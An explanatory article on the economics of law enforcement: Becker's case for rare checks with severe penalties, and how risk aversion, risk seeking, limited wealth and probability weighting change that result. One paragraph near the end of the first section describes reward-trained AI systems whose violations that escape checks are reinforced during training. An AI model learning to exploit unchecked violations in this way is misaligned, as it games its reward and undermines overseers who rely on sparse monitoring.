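# How risk attitudes and misjudged probabilities limit the trade of severe penalties for rare checks

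## What is Becker's case for rare checks and severe penalties?

The economics of law enforcement is the study of how an authority should detect and punish rule-breaking when detection costs money. It covers tax audits, traffic policing and pollution inspections as well as ordinary crime. The authority can catch a larger share of violators or punish those it catches more harshly. Inspectors and courts are expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so economists have asked how far severity can replace detection. The best-known answer, which grew out of the work of the American economist Gary Becker, is that severity can replace detection almost entirely. That answer depends on how people weigh a small chance of a very large loss.

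Part of Becker's idea is much older. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) note in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that a fine should rise as the chance of imposing it falls. In a 1968 essay, Becker asked how much detection the state should pay for, which Bentham and his contemporaries had not done. Treating the rate of detection as a choice raised the question of trading it against the severity of the penalty.

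### How the violator decides

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 essay, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

The simplest version of the calculation uses expected value, which is the average of a gamble's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If p is the detection probability (the chance that the enforcer checks a given violation and penalises it) and f is the severity of the penalty, then the expected penalty is p × f. Someone who cares only about expected value breaks the rule if the gain exceeds p × f and otherwise obeys.

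Suppose a violation brings a gain of 100, and the enforcer can choose among three schedules, each with an expected penalty of 120.

| Detection probability (p) | Severity (f) | Expected penalty (p × f) | Violator's net result without a penalty | Violator's net result with a penalty | Average net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 | 120 | +100 | −140 | −20 |
| 0.01 | 12,000 | 120 | +100 | −11,900 | −20 |
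| 0.0001 | 1,200,000 | 120 | +100 | −1,199,900 | −20 |

The violation loses 20 on average in every row, so a risk-neutral person, who is indifferent between a gamble and its expected value for certain, turns down all three gambles. If the violation were worth 130 to that person, they would go ahead in all three cases, with the same average gain in each. The split between p and f therefore doesn't affect their decision.

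Becker's own formula is more general, because people need not feel a loss in proportion to its size. Economists represent the felt value of money by a utility function U, and they assume that people maximise expected utility: the average of the utilities of the outcomes, not of the sums of money. If Y is the offender's income with the proceeds of the offence included, the expected utility of offending is

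EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

The person offends if this exceeds the utility of the income they would have had by staying honest.

The curvature of U determines the person's attitude to risk. If U is a straight line, each unit of money lost hurts as much as the one before, and the person is risk neutral, so ranking gambles by expected utility gives the same order as ranking them by expected value. If U is concave, it gets steeper as income falls, so the last units of a heavy fine hurt more than the first. The person is then risk averse, which means they prefer a gamble's expected value for certain to the gamble itself. If U is convex, the later units of the fine hurt less than the first, and the person is risk seeking.

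Becker compares how much a one per cent rise in the probability of detection, p, deters with how much a one per cent rise in the fine, f, does. The effect of raising p is proportional to the average utility lost per unit of fine, [U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f. The effect of raising f is proportional to the utility lost on the last unit of the fine, which is the slope of U at Y − f. If U is a straight line, these two quantities are equal, so both rises deter equally. If U is concave, the slope at Y − f is steeper than the average, so raising the fine deters more. If U is convex, that slope is shallower than the average, and raising the probability of detection deters more.

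### Why the enforcer prefers the rarest check

A risk-neutral violator is indifferent between the three schedules, but their enforcement costs differ greatly. Suppose a check costs 10 and there are 10,000 occasions on which someone could break the rule. The first schedule requires 5,000 checks and costs 50,000, the second requires 100 checks and costs 1,000, and the third requires one check and costs 10.

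Becker had real budgets in mind. Police and courts in the United States cost more than $3 billion in 1965, and wages made up 85 to 90 per cent of police costs. For seven major felonies, spending averaged about $500 per reported offence and $2,000 per arrest. A fine, by contrast, transfers money from the offender to somebody else, so society as a whole loses only the cost of collecting it. With prison, the offender's loss benefits nobody, and the public also pays for guards and buildings.

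Becker puts these costs into one expression for the social loss from crime:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O.

Here O is the number of offences, D is the harm they do minus what offenders gain, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the social cost of the punishments, with b equal to zero for fines and above one for prison. If offenders are risk neutral, O depends only on the product p × f, so halving p and doubling f leaves both O and D unchanged. The last term also stays the same, because it contains p and f only as a product, but C falls. The enforcer saves money each time it repeats this step, so the loss keeps falling as p approaches zero and f rises to keep p × f constant.

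This argument is easy to accept for fines because they cost little to impose, but it can also hold for prison. Doubling a prison sentence while convicting half as many people leaves the total time served unchanged, and Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion for prison as for fines when offenders are risk neutral.

The saving from rare checks and severe penalties depends on how quickly enforcement costs rise with the probability of detection. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow 1989) gives an example in which everyone starts with wealth of 12 and the forbidden act does harm of 1. The act is worth 0.1 to nine people in ten, and enforcement costs (25p)⁴ per head, where p is the probability of detection. A 4 per cent probability costs 1 per head, as much as the harm done if everybody committed the act. But a fine just above 12, about the most anyone could pay out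 of their wealth, deters the nine in ten at a probability of only 0.83 per cent. Enforcement then costs less than 0.002 per head and prevents a net harm of 0.81. Kaplow chose the cost curve for illustration, so the size of the saving is not an empirical estimate, but higher fines with rarer checks generally save money if people are risk neutral.

### The formal result

Later economists state Becker's result as the claim that the cheapest way to reach a given level of deterrence is to make the penalty as severe as possible and the probability of detection correspondingly low. Polinsky and Shavell prove it as follows. Suppose the enforcer has set a fine f below the highest feasible one, with a detection probability p. It could raise the fine and spend less on detection, keeping p × f constant. The same people would then break the rule, but enforcement would cost less, so the original fine cannot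 have been the best choice.

The "given deterrence" need not be complete. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best expected fine is somewhat lower than the harm done. If the two were equal, people who were only just deterred would gain about as much from the act as others would lose. Letting a few of them go ahead would therefore cause almost no net loss to society, and it would save money on detection.

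Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, separate the result into a claim about deterrence and a claim about cost. The deterrence claim is that if the gain from a violation is b (not the b in Becker's formula), a penalty of b/p is enough to deter anyone who is risk neutral or risk averse, for any p above zero. With a gain of 100, the minimum penalties for the three schedules are 200, 10,000 and 1,000,000, so each penalty in the table is a fifth above the minimum.

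Moving to a lower p and a higher penalty reduces the total social cost, provided that a one per cent rise in p adds proportionally more to the cost of enforcement than a one per cent rise in the penalty does. An ideal fine always meets this condition because it costs the same to administer whatever its size, but a punishment whose cost rises steeply with severity may not. Dhami and al-Nowaihi also prove that the deterrence claim holds under two leading rivals to expected utility theory.

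They also point out that the mathematics applies beyond the state. An employer who pays an agent to do a job, and can monitor the agent at some cost, faces the same choice. Economists who study incentives use the term "boiling in oil contract" for the corresponding arrangement, in which the employer hardly monitors the agent but imposes an extremely harsh penalty if misconduct is discovered.

The phrase commonly used for this result comes from Kolm's *A note on optimum tax evasion* (1973). Dhami and al-Nowaihi give it as "hang offenders with probability zero", while Neumaerker and Pech (2010) describe the claim as one about hanging tax evaders with a probability approaching zero. The second wording is more accurate, because at a probability of exactly zero the expected penalty is zero for any finite severity, and nobody has a reason to obey. If fines had no upper limit, a case that Kaplow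 calls unrealistic, the enforcer could deter everybody at negligible cost with a vanishingly small p.

Becker himself did not recommend rare checks and severe penalties. He thought that actual offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment. By his own test, this makes them risk seeking, and the cheapest policy for risk seekers generally combines a moderate probability with a moderate punishment. Polinsky and Shavell add that he never formally considered an upper bound on fines; other economists drew the extreme conclusion about a decade later. Becker used the risk-neutral argument to explain why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicted offenders severely but convicted few of them. He suggested that lowering the probability of conviction brings a visible saving and no obvious loss as long as the expected punishment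 does not fall, so there is constant political pressure to spend less on police and compensate with harsher sentences.

Becker also saw that the saving could disappear. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. C then depends on f as well as p, and a swap towards severity can raise the cost of enforcement. Much of the later literature that Dhami and al-Nowaihi survey examines similar problems. Enormous fines do great harm when they fall on innocent people, they tempt officials to collude in acquittals, and the public may find them unfair. An enforcer might avoid severe penalties for any of these reasons, even if violators behaved exactly as the model assumes.

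### What the swap assumes about the violator

For the three schedules to be interchangeable, violators must respond only to the product p × f. This is a strong assumption because it requires the felt loss, meaning how bad a penalty is to the person weighing it, to be proportional to the nominal penalty. A penalty of 1,200,000 must feel exactly 5,000 times as bad as one of 240. If it feels worse than that, the third schedule deters more than the first, and if it feels less bad, the third deters less. Replacing frequent small penalties with rare large ones can also leave risk-averse people worse off if the threat fails to deter them.

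The violator must also act on the correct probability. Becker says that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge, but his formula uses the same probability, p, for the offender's decision as for the enforcer's spending. Small probabilities leave a lot of room for error. A person who mistakes 0.0001 for 0.001 calculates an expected penalty of 1,200 instead of 120, and one who treats 0.0001 as zero expects no penalty at all and commits the violation to gain the 100. Dhami and al-Nowaihi quote the economist Steven Levitt's remark that the threat of execution should not deter a rational criminal, given how rarely and how slowly American authorities carry out executions. They reply that this may well be true of people, but that it does not fit expected utility theory, under which a severe enough penalty deters at any probability above zero.

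Finally, the formula treats the gain and the penalty as simultaneous, though in practice the gain comes at once and the penalty, if it comes, months or years later. A violator who discounts the penalty by a fifth for the delay faces an expected penalty of 96, less than the gain of 100. When a more severe penalty means more years in prison, the discount also grows with severity, because the added years come last. Becker touches on this when he remarks that the young are probably less affected than other offenders by future consequences and so harder to deter.

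All of these assumptions concern someone who knows of a threat and weighs it, which a reward-trained system need not do. In reinforcement learning, which engineers use to train many AI systems, the system attempts a task many times, a program or person gives each attempt a score called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of behaviour more frequent. Nobody has to tell the system that a penalty exists, and it need not have any estimate of p or f. The penalty affects training only as a low score on an actual attempt, so the system must first commit the violation and the enforcer must then check it. Every violation that escapes the check scores its gain of 100, and training reinforces it. A person, by contrast, can read about a fine of 1,200,000 and never commit the offence. Language models can fit both descriptions, since developers train them on rewards and can also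 tell them about a penalty in words.

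## How do risk aversion and risk seeking change the result?

Risk-averse people are not indifferent between the three schedules, even though each has an expected penalty of 120. For example, a person might own 20,000 and have logarithmic utility, U(x) = ln x. This is a common choice of concave function, and it implies that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at every level of wealth. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure change in wealth that this person would find exactly as good or as bad as the gamble.

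Under the first schedule (p = 0.5, f = 240), the violator ends up with 20,100 or 19,860, each with probability one half. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is as good as having √(20,100 × 19,860), or about 19,980, for certain. Violating is therefore worth about −20, almost exactly its average result. Under the second schedule (p = 0.01, f = 12,000), the gamble is as good as having 20,100^0.99 × 8,100^0.01, or about 19,918, for certain, so violating is worth about −82. The average result is still −20, and the other 62 comes from the violator's dislike of a small chance of losing more than half of what they own. The third schedule is left out of the comparison because nobody with 20,000 can pay a fine of 1,200,000.

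The rare, severe penalty thus deters a risk-averse person more than the frequent, mild one. This benefits an enforcer who cares only about the number of violations and the cost of checking. At p = 0.01, a fine of about 9,100 deters the risk-averse person as much as the first schedule does, whereas deterring a risk-neutral person equally would take the full 12,000. The objection to severe penalties concerns the people who violate anyway.

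### The cost of risk to those who still violate

Most economists who study enforcement count everyone's welfare, including that of offenders. A fine only transfers money, but a small chance of a very large fine lowers total welfare, because a risk-averse offender suffers more from it than the state collects on average.

Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, first proved that the burden of risk on risk-averse people can make the highest possible fine a mistake. In their model, people gain one of two amounts from the act, and for some the gain exceeds the harm. Deterring those people would spare them the risk of a fine, but society is better off if they act.

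Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 occasions for a violation offer a gain of 100, and the other 1,000 offer a gain of 5,000, well above the harm. Everyone owns 20,000 and has logarithmic utility, and a check still costs 10. For each of three fines, the table shows the lowest detection probability that deters the 9,000 low-gain violations, and the cost of that policy.

| Fine | Detection probability needed | Cost of checks | Cost of risk to the 1,000 who act | Total |
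|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 41.5% | 41,520 | 280 | 41,800 |
| 2,400 | 3.92% | 3,920 | 4,630 | 8,550 |
| 12,000 | 0.55% | 550 | 23,700 | 24,250 |

A fine of 12,000 leaves each person who acts as badly off as a certain loss of about 90 would, but the state receives only 66 from them on average, so the other 24 benefits nobody. Moving from the middle fine to the highest saves about 3,400 on checks but adds about 19,000 in losses from risk, so the middle fine is the best of the three.

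In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell explain the same loss in terms of public revenue. If people are risk averse, an enforcer that raises the fine can cut p more than proportionally without weakening deterrence. The expected fine p × f therefore falls, and taxpayers have to make up the lost revenue. They also show that the best fine must be below the maximum if checking is cheap enough and people are not too poor. If checks were free, the enforcer would detect every violation and set the fine equal to the harm, so offenders would face no uncertainty about the fine. A very small cost of checking changes this policy only slightly.

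Risk aversion is an argument against ruinous fines, but it does not justify fines that are tiny compared with wealth. Doubling the fine from 240 to 480 and halving p to 0.25 changes the value of the gamble only from about −20 to about −21. Most actual fines are far from ruinous. Polinsky and Shavell note that American fines for most parking violations were below $50, that the usual penalty for underpaying income tax was about 20 per cent of the shortfall, and that tax inspectors audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns in 1995. They conclude that the authorities could double many such fines, check less and deter just as much.

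The problem can remain even when no violation is worth committing and society would therefore like to deter everyone. Kaplow (1992) studies this case with tax evasion and many common crimes in mind. Deterring the last few people often costs more than it is worth, so some still violate and bear the risk. He finds that the enforcer may then do best to check more than the ordinary benefits of deterrence would justify, because each additional person deterred is one fewer person bearing that risk.

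Suppose the fine stays at 12,000, and on each of the 1,000 remaining occasions a violation would bring a gain of 130 and cause harm of 130.10. A detection probability of 0.55 per cent deters the 9,000 but not these people. Raising it to 0.71 per cent deters them too, but takes about 17 more checks, at a total cost of 170. Their violations do a net harm of only 100 in total, so on the usual reckoning the extra checks are not worth the money. But if they violate, they also bear a risk that costs them about 34 each, or 34,000 altogether, and including this cost makes the extra checks worthwhile.

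If the remaining violators gain so much that deterring them would be very expensive, Kaplow's other remedy is to lower the fine, which reduces the risk they bear. The enforcer must then check more often to deter the others, as in the table above. Polinsky and Shavell point out that, with risk aversion, it may even be best to deter some people whose gain exceeds the harm, to spare them the risk of a fine.

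### When complete deterrence removes the objection

If the threat deters everyone, nobody pays the fine or bears any risk, however large the fine is. With 10,000 people who would each gain 100 from a violation, a fine of 12,000 at a detection probability just above 0.55 per cent stops every violation. The enforcer can then choose the highest fine and the rarest check, just as in the risk-neutral case.

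A legal rule that punishes only people at fault can leave nobody at risk of a fine, even where some harmful acts are worth committing. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, describe a precaution that costs $700 and would prevent $1,000 of harm. If the authority detects a quarter of cases and fines anyone who omitted the precaution $4,000, the expected fine is $1,000, so people prefer to spend the $700. Someone whose precaution would have cost more than the harm is not at fault and pays nothing. Because nobody bears a risk, the highest fine is again the cheapest policy. But the authority has to know what the precaution would have cost each person, as well as the harm.

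This escape works only if nobody makes mistakes. People forget to feed parking meters and misread tax rules, and Kaplow adds that others violate on purpose but underestimate the fine or the chance of detection. A very high fine does little to deter such people and exposes them to a lot of risk. More checks and lower penalties may be better for a population that contains many of them, even if this fails to deter some well-informed violators.

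Risk aversion about prison terms makes deterrence less expensive for the public. If each additional year is harder to bear than the one before, a longer sentence again allows a more than proportional cut in p, so the average time served per violation falls. Since the public pays for prisons, this saves money, whereas the same effect with fines reduces public revenue. Polinsky and Shavell therefore find that risk aversion about prison terms strengthens the case for the longest possible sentence.

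### Why a stronger response to detection implies risk seeking

Becker's test of risk attitudes compares the effects of equal percentage changes in p and f. It follows from his formula for the expected utility of an offence, EU, in which Y is income including the proceeds. Differentiating the formula gives

∂EU/∂p = −[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] and ∂EU/∂f = −p × U′(Y − f).

A one per cent rise in p therefore lowers expected utility by 0.01 × p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)], and a one per cent rise in f lowers it by 0.01 × p × f × U′(Y − f). Dividing both by 0.01 × p × f shows that the change in p has the larger effect exactly when

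[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f).

Becker's inequality compares the average slope of U over the range of the fine with its slope at the bottom of that range. The average slope is greater when U is convex (risk seeking) and smaller when U is concave (risk averse).

If a utility function is concave at some incomes and convex at others, the gap between the two sides, multiplied by f, equals the integral of (Y − x) × U″(x) from Y − f to Y. This is a weighted sum of the curvature of U, with the most weight on the lowest incomes. A person who responds more to p than to f is thus, as Becker puts it, risk seeking on balance over the range of the fine, though perhaps not at every income in that range.

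Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals’ Risk Preferences*, show the same thing without calculus. If an offender faces a 50 per cent chance of a $500 fine, raising either the chance to 60 per cent or the fine to $600 is an increase of a fifth and brings the expected fine from $250 to $300. The variance, a measure of how widely the outcomes spread, is 60,000 with the higher chance and 90,000 with the higher fine. The higher fine therefore deters a risk-averse person more, because they dislike the wider spread. Only a risk seeker, who prefers the wider spread, is deterred more by the higher chance of detection.

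### The price of rare checks when people are risk seeking

The pain of a loss may grow less than in proportion to its size, an idea also found in prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice. If the felt loss is the square root of the fine, a fine four times as large feels only twice as bad. The expected felt loss is p × √f, so a one per cent rise in the probability p increases it by one per cent, while a one per cent rise in the fine f increases it by only about half a per cent.

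Under the first schedule, the expected felt loss is 0.5 × √240, or about 7.7. Suppose the gain from violating feels worth slightly less than 7.7 on the same scale, so this schedule only just deters. Under the second schedule, the expected felt loss is 0.01 × √12,000, or about 1.1, so the person violates. To restore the original deterrence at p = 0.01, √f must be about 775, which requires a fine of 600,000. The detection probability is then 50 times lower than under the first schedule, but the fine is 2,500 times higher, because with this felt loss the fine must rise in proportion to 1/p².

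The next table shows the fine that deters each of three kinds of people as much as the first schedule does. The risk-averse person has logarithmic utility and wealth of 20,000. The other two columns ignore limits on what people can pay.

| Detection probability | Risk averse | Risk neutral | Risk seeking (felt loss √f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 1,170 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,080 | 12,000 | 600,000 |
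| 0.0001 | nearly 20,100 | 1,200,000 | 6,000,000,000 |

These terms are bad for the enforcer, but it can still save money by raising fines and checking less often. At p = 0.01, the checks still cost 1,000 instead of 50,000, and an ideal fine costs no more to impose at 600,000 than at 240. If fines had no upper limit, every further cut in p would save money, even with a population of risk seekers.

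Prison is different because longer sentences cost more money. If the felt loss from a sentence grows with the square root of its length, the same move from p = 0.5 to p = 0.01 multiplies each sentence by 2,500 and the average time served per violation by 50. The extra prison costs can easily exceed the savings on detection, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best sentence may then be below the maximum. They consider risk seeking more plausible for prison than for money, because the stigma of having been in prison and the brutality of the first years may account for much of the suffering, so later years add less.

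A similar argument led Becker to expect that good policy usually operates where offenders are risk seeking. If they are risk neutral or risk averse, the enforcer can keep cutting p and raising f without increasing the cost of punishment. The saving stops only when offenders are risk seeking enough to make the added severity expensive. Crime then does not pay, in the sense that offenders accept a lower average income than they could earn in less risky legal work.

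### How a limit on felt loss sets a lowest detection probability

Whether p can approach zero depends on whether the felt loss can grow without limit. Let v(f) be the felt loss from a penalty f, and G the gain on the same scale. The threat deters if p × v(f) is at least G. If v has no upper limit, then for any p above zero, some penalty has a felt loss of at least G/p and therefore deters. If v(f) is the square root of f, the penalty needed is (G/p)², which is enormous for small p but finite.

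Now suppose the felt loss never exceeds some value V, however severe the penalty. Then p × v(f) can never exceed p × V, so no penalty deters if p is below G/V. G/V is therefore the lowest detection probability the enforcer can use.

For instance, let v(f) = 2,000 × f / (f + 2,000). A small fine then feels about as bad as its nominal size, and no fine ever feels as bad as a loss of 2,000. To deter someone who stands to gain 100, the detection probability must exceed the limit of 100/2,000, or 5 per cent. The first schedule still deters, with an expected felt loss of 107, but the second produces only 17 and the third 0.2. The fine must be 10,000 at a detection probability of 6 per cent, and 100,000 at 5.1 per cent. Checking can never cost less than 5,000, whereas a single check costing 10 was enough in the risk-neutral calculation.

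Limited wealth is the most obvious source of such a bound. A fine of 1,200,000 can take at most 20,100 from a risk-neutral violator who has only that much to lose, including the gain, so the detection probability must be at least 100/20,100, or about 0.5 per cent, to deter them. The limit is much tighter for people who own very little. Polinsky and Shavell cite an American survey in which almost half of jail inmates reported an income below $600 in the month before their arrest, and they see this as a reason the law uses prison for serious crimes. Prison raises the bound but may not remove it, since nobody can serve more than a lifetime.

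A limit on the fine does not always limit the felt loss. Under logarithmic utility, the felt loss grows without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a fine that takes almost everything deters at any detection probability above zero. This explains the odd entry of nearly 20,100 in the bottom row of the table. This result depends entirely on the assumption that being penniless is infinitely bad, and an enforcer would be unwise to rely on it.

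### What is known of offenders' risk attitudes

The belief that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity goes back at least to 1764, when the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued for it. Becker believed that offenders are risk seeking, and he found support for this in two early studies of seven serious crimes across American states. In those studies, the probability of punishment usually had a larger effect on the number of offences than its severity did.

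Later evidence of this kind is weaker than its reputation suggests. Mungan and Klick re-examine Jeffrey Grogger's much-cited 1991 study of California arrest records. Grogger measured each person's chance of punishment by their past convictions per arrest, and severity by the average length of their past prison sentences. He found that the chance of punishment had a larger and statistically clearer effect than severity. Mungan and Klick object that people may judge their prospects from more than their own records, and that nothing in the data resembles random assignment. Grogger also compared the effect of one unit of probability with that of one month in prison, but Becker's condition concerns equal percentage changes.

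Even clear evidence that the chance of detection deters more than the severity of punishment would not prove that offenders are risk seeking. Neilson and Winter (1997), in *On criminals' risk attitudes*, accept that people who maximise expected utility and respond more to certainty must be risk seeking, but show that such people can be risk averse under weaker assumptions about how they choose. In one version, described by Mungan and Klick, a conviction makes people enjoy their wealth less, perhaps because friends avoid them. In another, people do not weigh probabilities in proportion to their size.

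If every conviction brings a fixed loss F from stigma on top of the penalty f, a risk-neutral person's expected loss is p × (f + F). A one per cent rise in p raises this loss by more than a one per cent rise in f, because F stays the same. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, point to another such loss, the confiscation of the offender's gain. In the running example this gain is 100, so the expected loss is 170 under the first schedule, 121 under the second and just over 120 under the third. The frequent check therefore deters more, even though the person is indifferent to risk. The enforcer can still lower p towards zero by setting a somewhat higher fine to compensate.

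In *Criminals and risk attitude*, Langlais argues that strong risk aversion is inconsistent with responding more to the probability of punishment than to its severity, whichever theory of choice one adopts. In the usual definition, a strongly risk-averse person dislikes any change that spreads out the possible outcomes without changing their average. Replacing the more frequent $500 fine in Mungan and Klick's example with the $600 fine is such a change, so a strongly risk-averse person must find the $600 fine worse. Langlais suggests that a milder form of risk aversion may fit the evidence, and that risk seeking may fit it better.

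Offenders may also have different attitudes to different penalties. Michael Block and Robert Lind showed in 1975 that someone can be risk averse about money and risk seeking about prison terms. Mungan and Klick stress that most evidence of ordinary people's risk aversion comes from gambles over money. In *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*, they argue that discounting the future can produce a similar pattern. *Coddling Fatalistic Criminals* (1997) models risk-neutral people who expect a long series of criminal opportunities. These people take big chances for very small gains and so appear risk seeking. If the series is long enough, a higher detection probability increases crime in this model.

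The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Michael Block and Vernon Gerety published in 1995. Students at the University of Arizona and inmates of an Arizona state prison bid for contracts and could collude to raise their profits. Block and Gerety varied both the probability and the size of a monetary penalty for collusion. The students responded more to severity and the prisoners more to certainty. The prisoners even appeared to collude more as the penalty grew. Mungan and Klick consider this the strongest evidence that offenders respond more to certainty, because the choices had real financial consequences and the experiment avoids the omitted-variable bias they see in Grogger's study. Yet both groups appeared risk averse in their answers to hypothetical survey questions, and presumably none of the prisoners had been imprisoned for bid rigging.

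## What if people overweight or ignore small stated probabilities?

People can make two kinds of error about a small chance of punishment. They may hold a false belief about it, such as thinking that the enforcer checks one violation in 1,000 when the true figure is one in 10,000. Or they may know the figure but give it too much or too little weight when they decide. Publishing the rate of checks helps correct false beliefs, but it doesn't help people who already know the rate and weigh it badly. The two errors can affect the Becker result in opposite directions.

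### How people weigh the odds they know

Economists describe this overweighting and underweighting with a probability weighting function, w(p), which gives the probability a person acts on when the stated probability is p. Much of the evidence for it goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They pointed out that someone forced to play Russian roulette would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to go from four bullets to three, although both changes reduce the chance of death by the same amount, one sixth.

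Kahneman and Tversky also offered 95 people a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 80 per cent of them took the certain 3,000. When both probabilities were divided by four, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory rules out this reversal, because dividing both probabilities by the same number cannot change which option has the higher expected utility. The reversal makes sense if people treat the step from 80 per cent to certainty as much larger than the step from 20 to 25 per cent.

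In a survey of this research, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, single out a formula that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998 as the one with the strongest empirical support. Its simplest version is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with w(0) = 0.

If α is 1, then w(p) = p and the person weighs probabilities correctly. If α is below 1, the person overweights probabilities below about 37 per cent and underweights higher ones. With α = 0.65, a chance of 0.5 counts as 0.455, a chance of 0.01 counts as 0.067 and a chance of 0.0001 counts as 0.0145. When the stated probability falls 100-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, the weight falls less than fivefold.

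People show the same pattern with losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 results, people judged a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 to be as bad as a certain loss of 8, though the average loss is only 5. They judged a 95 per cent chance of losing 100 to be as bad as a certain loss of 84, though the average loss is 95.

### Two theories that use these weights

Replacing each probability in the expected utility formula with w(p), the obvious way to use a weighting function, leads to absurd choices. Suppose a coin toss pays 100 on heads and 101 on tails. With α = 0.65, each side of the coin has a weight of 0.455, so a person with a linear utility function would value the toss at about 91. They would rather have 100 for certain, even though the toss never pays less.

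Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, avoids this problem by applying w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. A violator's better outcome is to escape the penalty, which happens with probability 1 − p and so has a weight of w(1 − p). The penalty takes the remaining weight, and the value of violating is

[1 − w(1 − p)] × U(Y − f) + w(1 − p) × U(Y),

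where Y is again income including the proceeds. The weights always add up to one, so nobody prefers an option that is plainly worse. With α = 0.65, a 1 per cent chance of a penalty has a weight of 0.049.

Cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision of their earlier theory, keeps this idea and adds a reference point. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point such as their present wealth. Each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before, and losses hurt more than equal gains please (loss aversion). Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a gain of x feels like x^0.88 and a loss of x like 2.25 × x^0.88. Gains and losses are weighted separately, so a penalty that leaves the violator with a loss has a weight of w(p).

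### What overweighting does to the three schedules

The next table applies these numbers to the three schedules. It leaves out the loss-aversion factor of 2.25, which would raise every entry in the last two columns by the same proportion. It also treats the penalty as a separate loss, without subtracting the gain of 100.

| Detection probability | Severity | w(p) | Felt loss f^0.88 | p × felt loss | w(p) × felt loss |
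|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 | 0.455 | 124 | 62 | 57 |
| 0.01 | 12,000 | 0.067 | 3,890 | 39 | 262 |
| 0.0001 | 1,200,000 | 0.0145 | 223,700 | 22 | 3,240 |

If people weighed probabilities correctly, the rarest check would deter least, as it does for the risk seekers in the previous section. Overweighting small probabilities reverses this, so that checking one violation in 10,000 deters over 50 times as strongly as checking every second one.

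The enforcer can therefore set lower fines, which are easier to collect. At p = 0.01, a fine of about 2,100 deters as much as the first schedule does, whereas deterring a risk-neutral person would take the full 12,000. At p = 0.0001, a fine of about 12,000 is enough, rather than 1,200,000.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If x = −ln p and f = 120/p, the logarithm of the weighted felt loss is a constant plus 0.88x − x^0.65. As p approaches zero, x grows without limit, and 0.88x eventually outgrows x^0.65. The same is true for any positive exponent in place of 0.88 and any α below 1 in place of 0.65. With the values used here, once p is below about 0.66, every further cut strengthens deterrence.

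The size of the effect is less certain, because the table combines parameter values from different sources. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, observe that much of the literature estimates only some of the theory's parameters or borrows values from earlier studies. The weight at 0.0001 is also an extrapolation, because an experiment with chances of 5 per cent and above cannot show how people treat one chance in 10,000.

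### Why the Becker result becomes harder to reject

The proof by Dhami and al-Nowaihi, mentioned earlier, covers both rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, so replacing expected utility theory with either one does not explain why rare, severe penalties fail to deter. Under rank-dependent utility, a penalty of b/[1 − w(1 − p)], where b is the gain from the violation, deters anyone whose utility function is straight or concave. With b = 100 and α = 0.65, this penalty is about 2,040 instead of 10,000 at p = 0.01, and 39,900 instead of 1,000,000 at p = 0.0001.

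Under cumulative prospect theory, the answer could depend on which of three reference points a person uses. Some people see honest income as a gain compared with what they expect of themselves. Others regret the money they could have made by breaking the rule, so they experience honesty as a loss. The rest use the income they rationally expect as their reference point. As p approaches zero and the penalty rises to b/p, the threat deters all three groups.

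For people whose reference point is their expected income, the proof also gives the weakest loss aversion at which a penalty of b/p deters:

θ* = [w(1 − p) / w(p)] × [p / (1 − p)]^0.88.

Here θ is the factor by which losses outweigh equal gains. With α = 0.65, θ* is 1 at p = 0.5, about 0.25 at p = 0.01 and about 0.02 at p = 0.0001. Prospect theory assumes that θ is at least 1, so at the two lower probabilities θ is well above θ* and the threat deters.

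In *Hang 'em with probability zero*, an earlier version of the work, Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2006) found that the Becker result holds under rank-dependent utility but fails in plausible cases under prospect theory. By 2010 they had concluded that it holds under both. They call the conflict between this result and actual behaviour the Becker paradox, and in *The Behavioral Economics of Crime and Punishment* (2010) they argue that none of the usual explanations for it is satisfactory.

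The paradox combines two observations that may have different causes. First, authorities rarely pair the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible rate of checks. Limited wealth, the burden of risk and the danger of punishing innocent people are good reasons not to, even if every potential violator is fully rational. Second, many people accept a small chance of disaster for little benefit, and explaining this may require a different account of how they weigh probabilities.

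### When people treat a small probability as zero

Kahneman and Tversky's original theory of 1979 allowed for such behaviour. They thought that people first simplify a choice, and may discard very unlikely outcomes before comparing the rest. On this account, people either neglect or overweight highly unlikely events. They drew a weighting function with breaks near zero and one, and did not specify what happens there. The 1992 theory needed a continuous function, so they dropped the simplifying stage, and with it the neglect of small probabilities.

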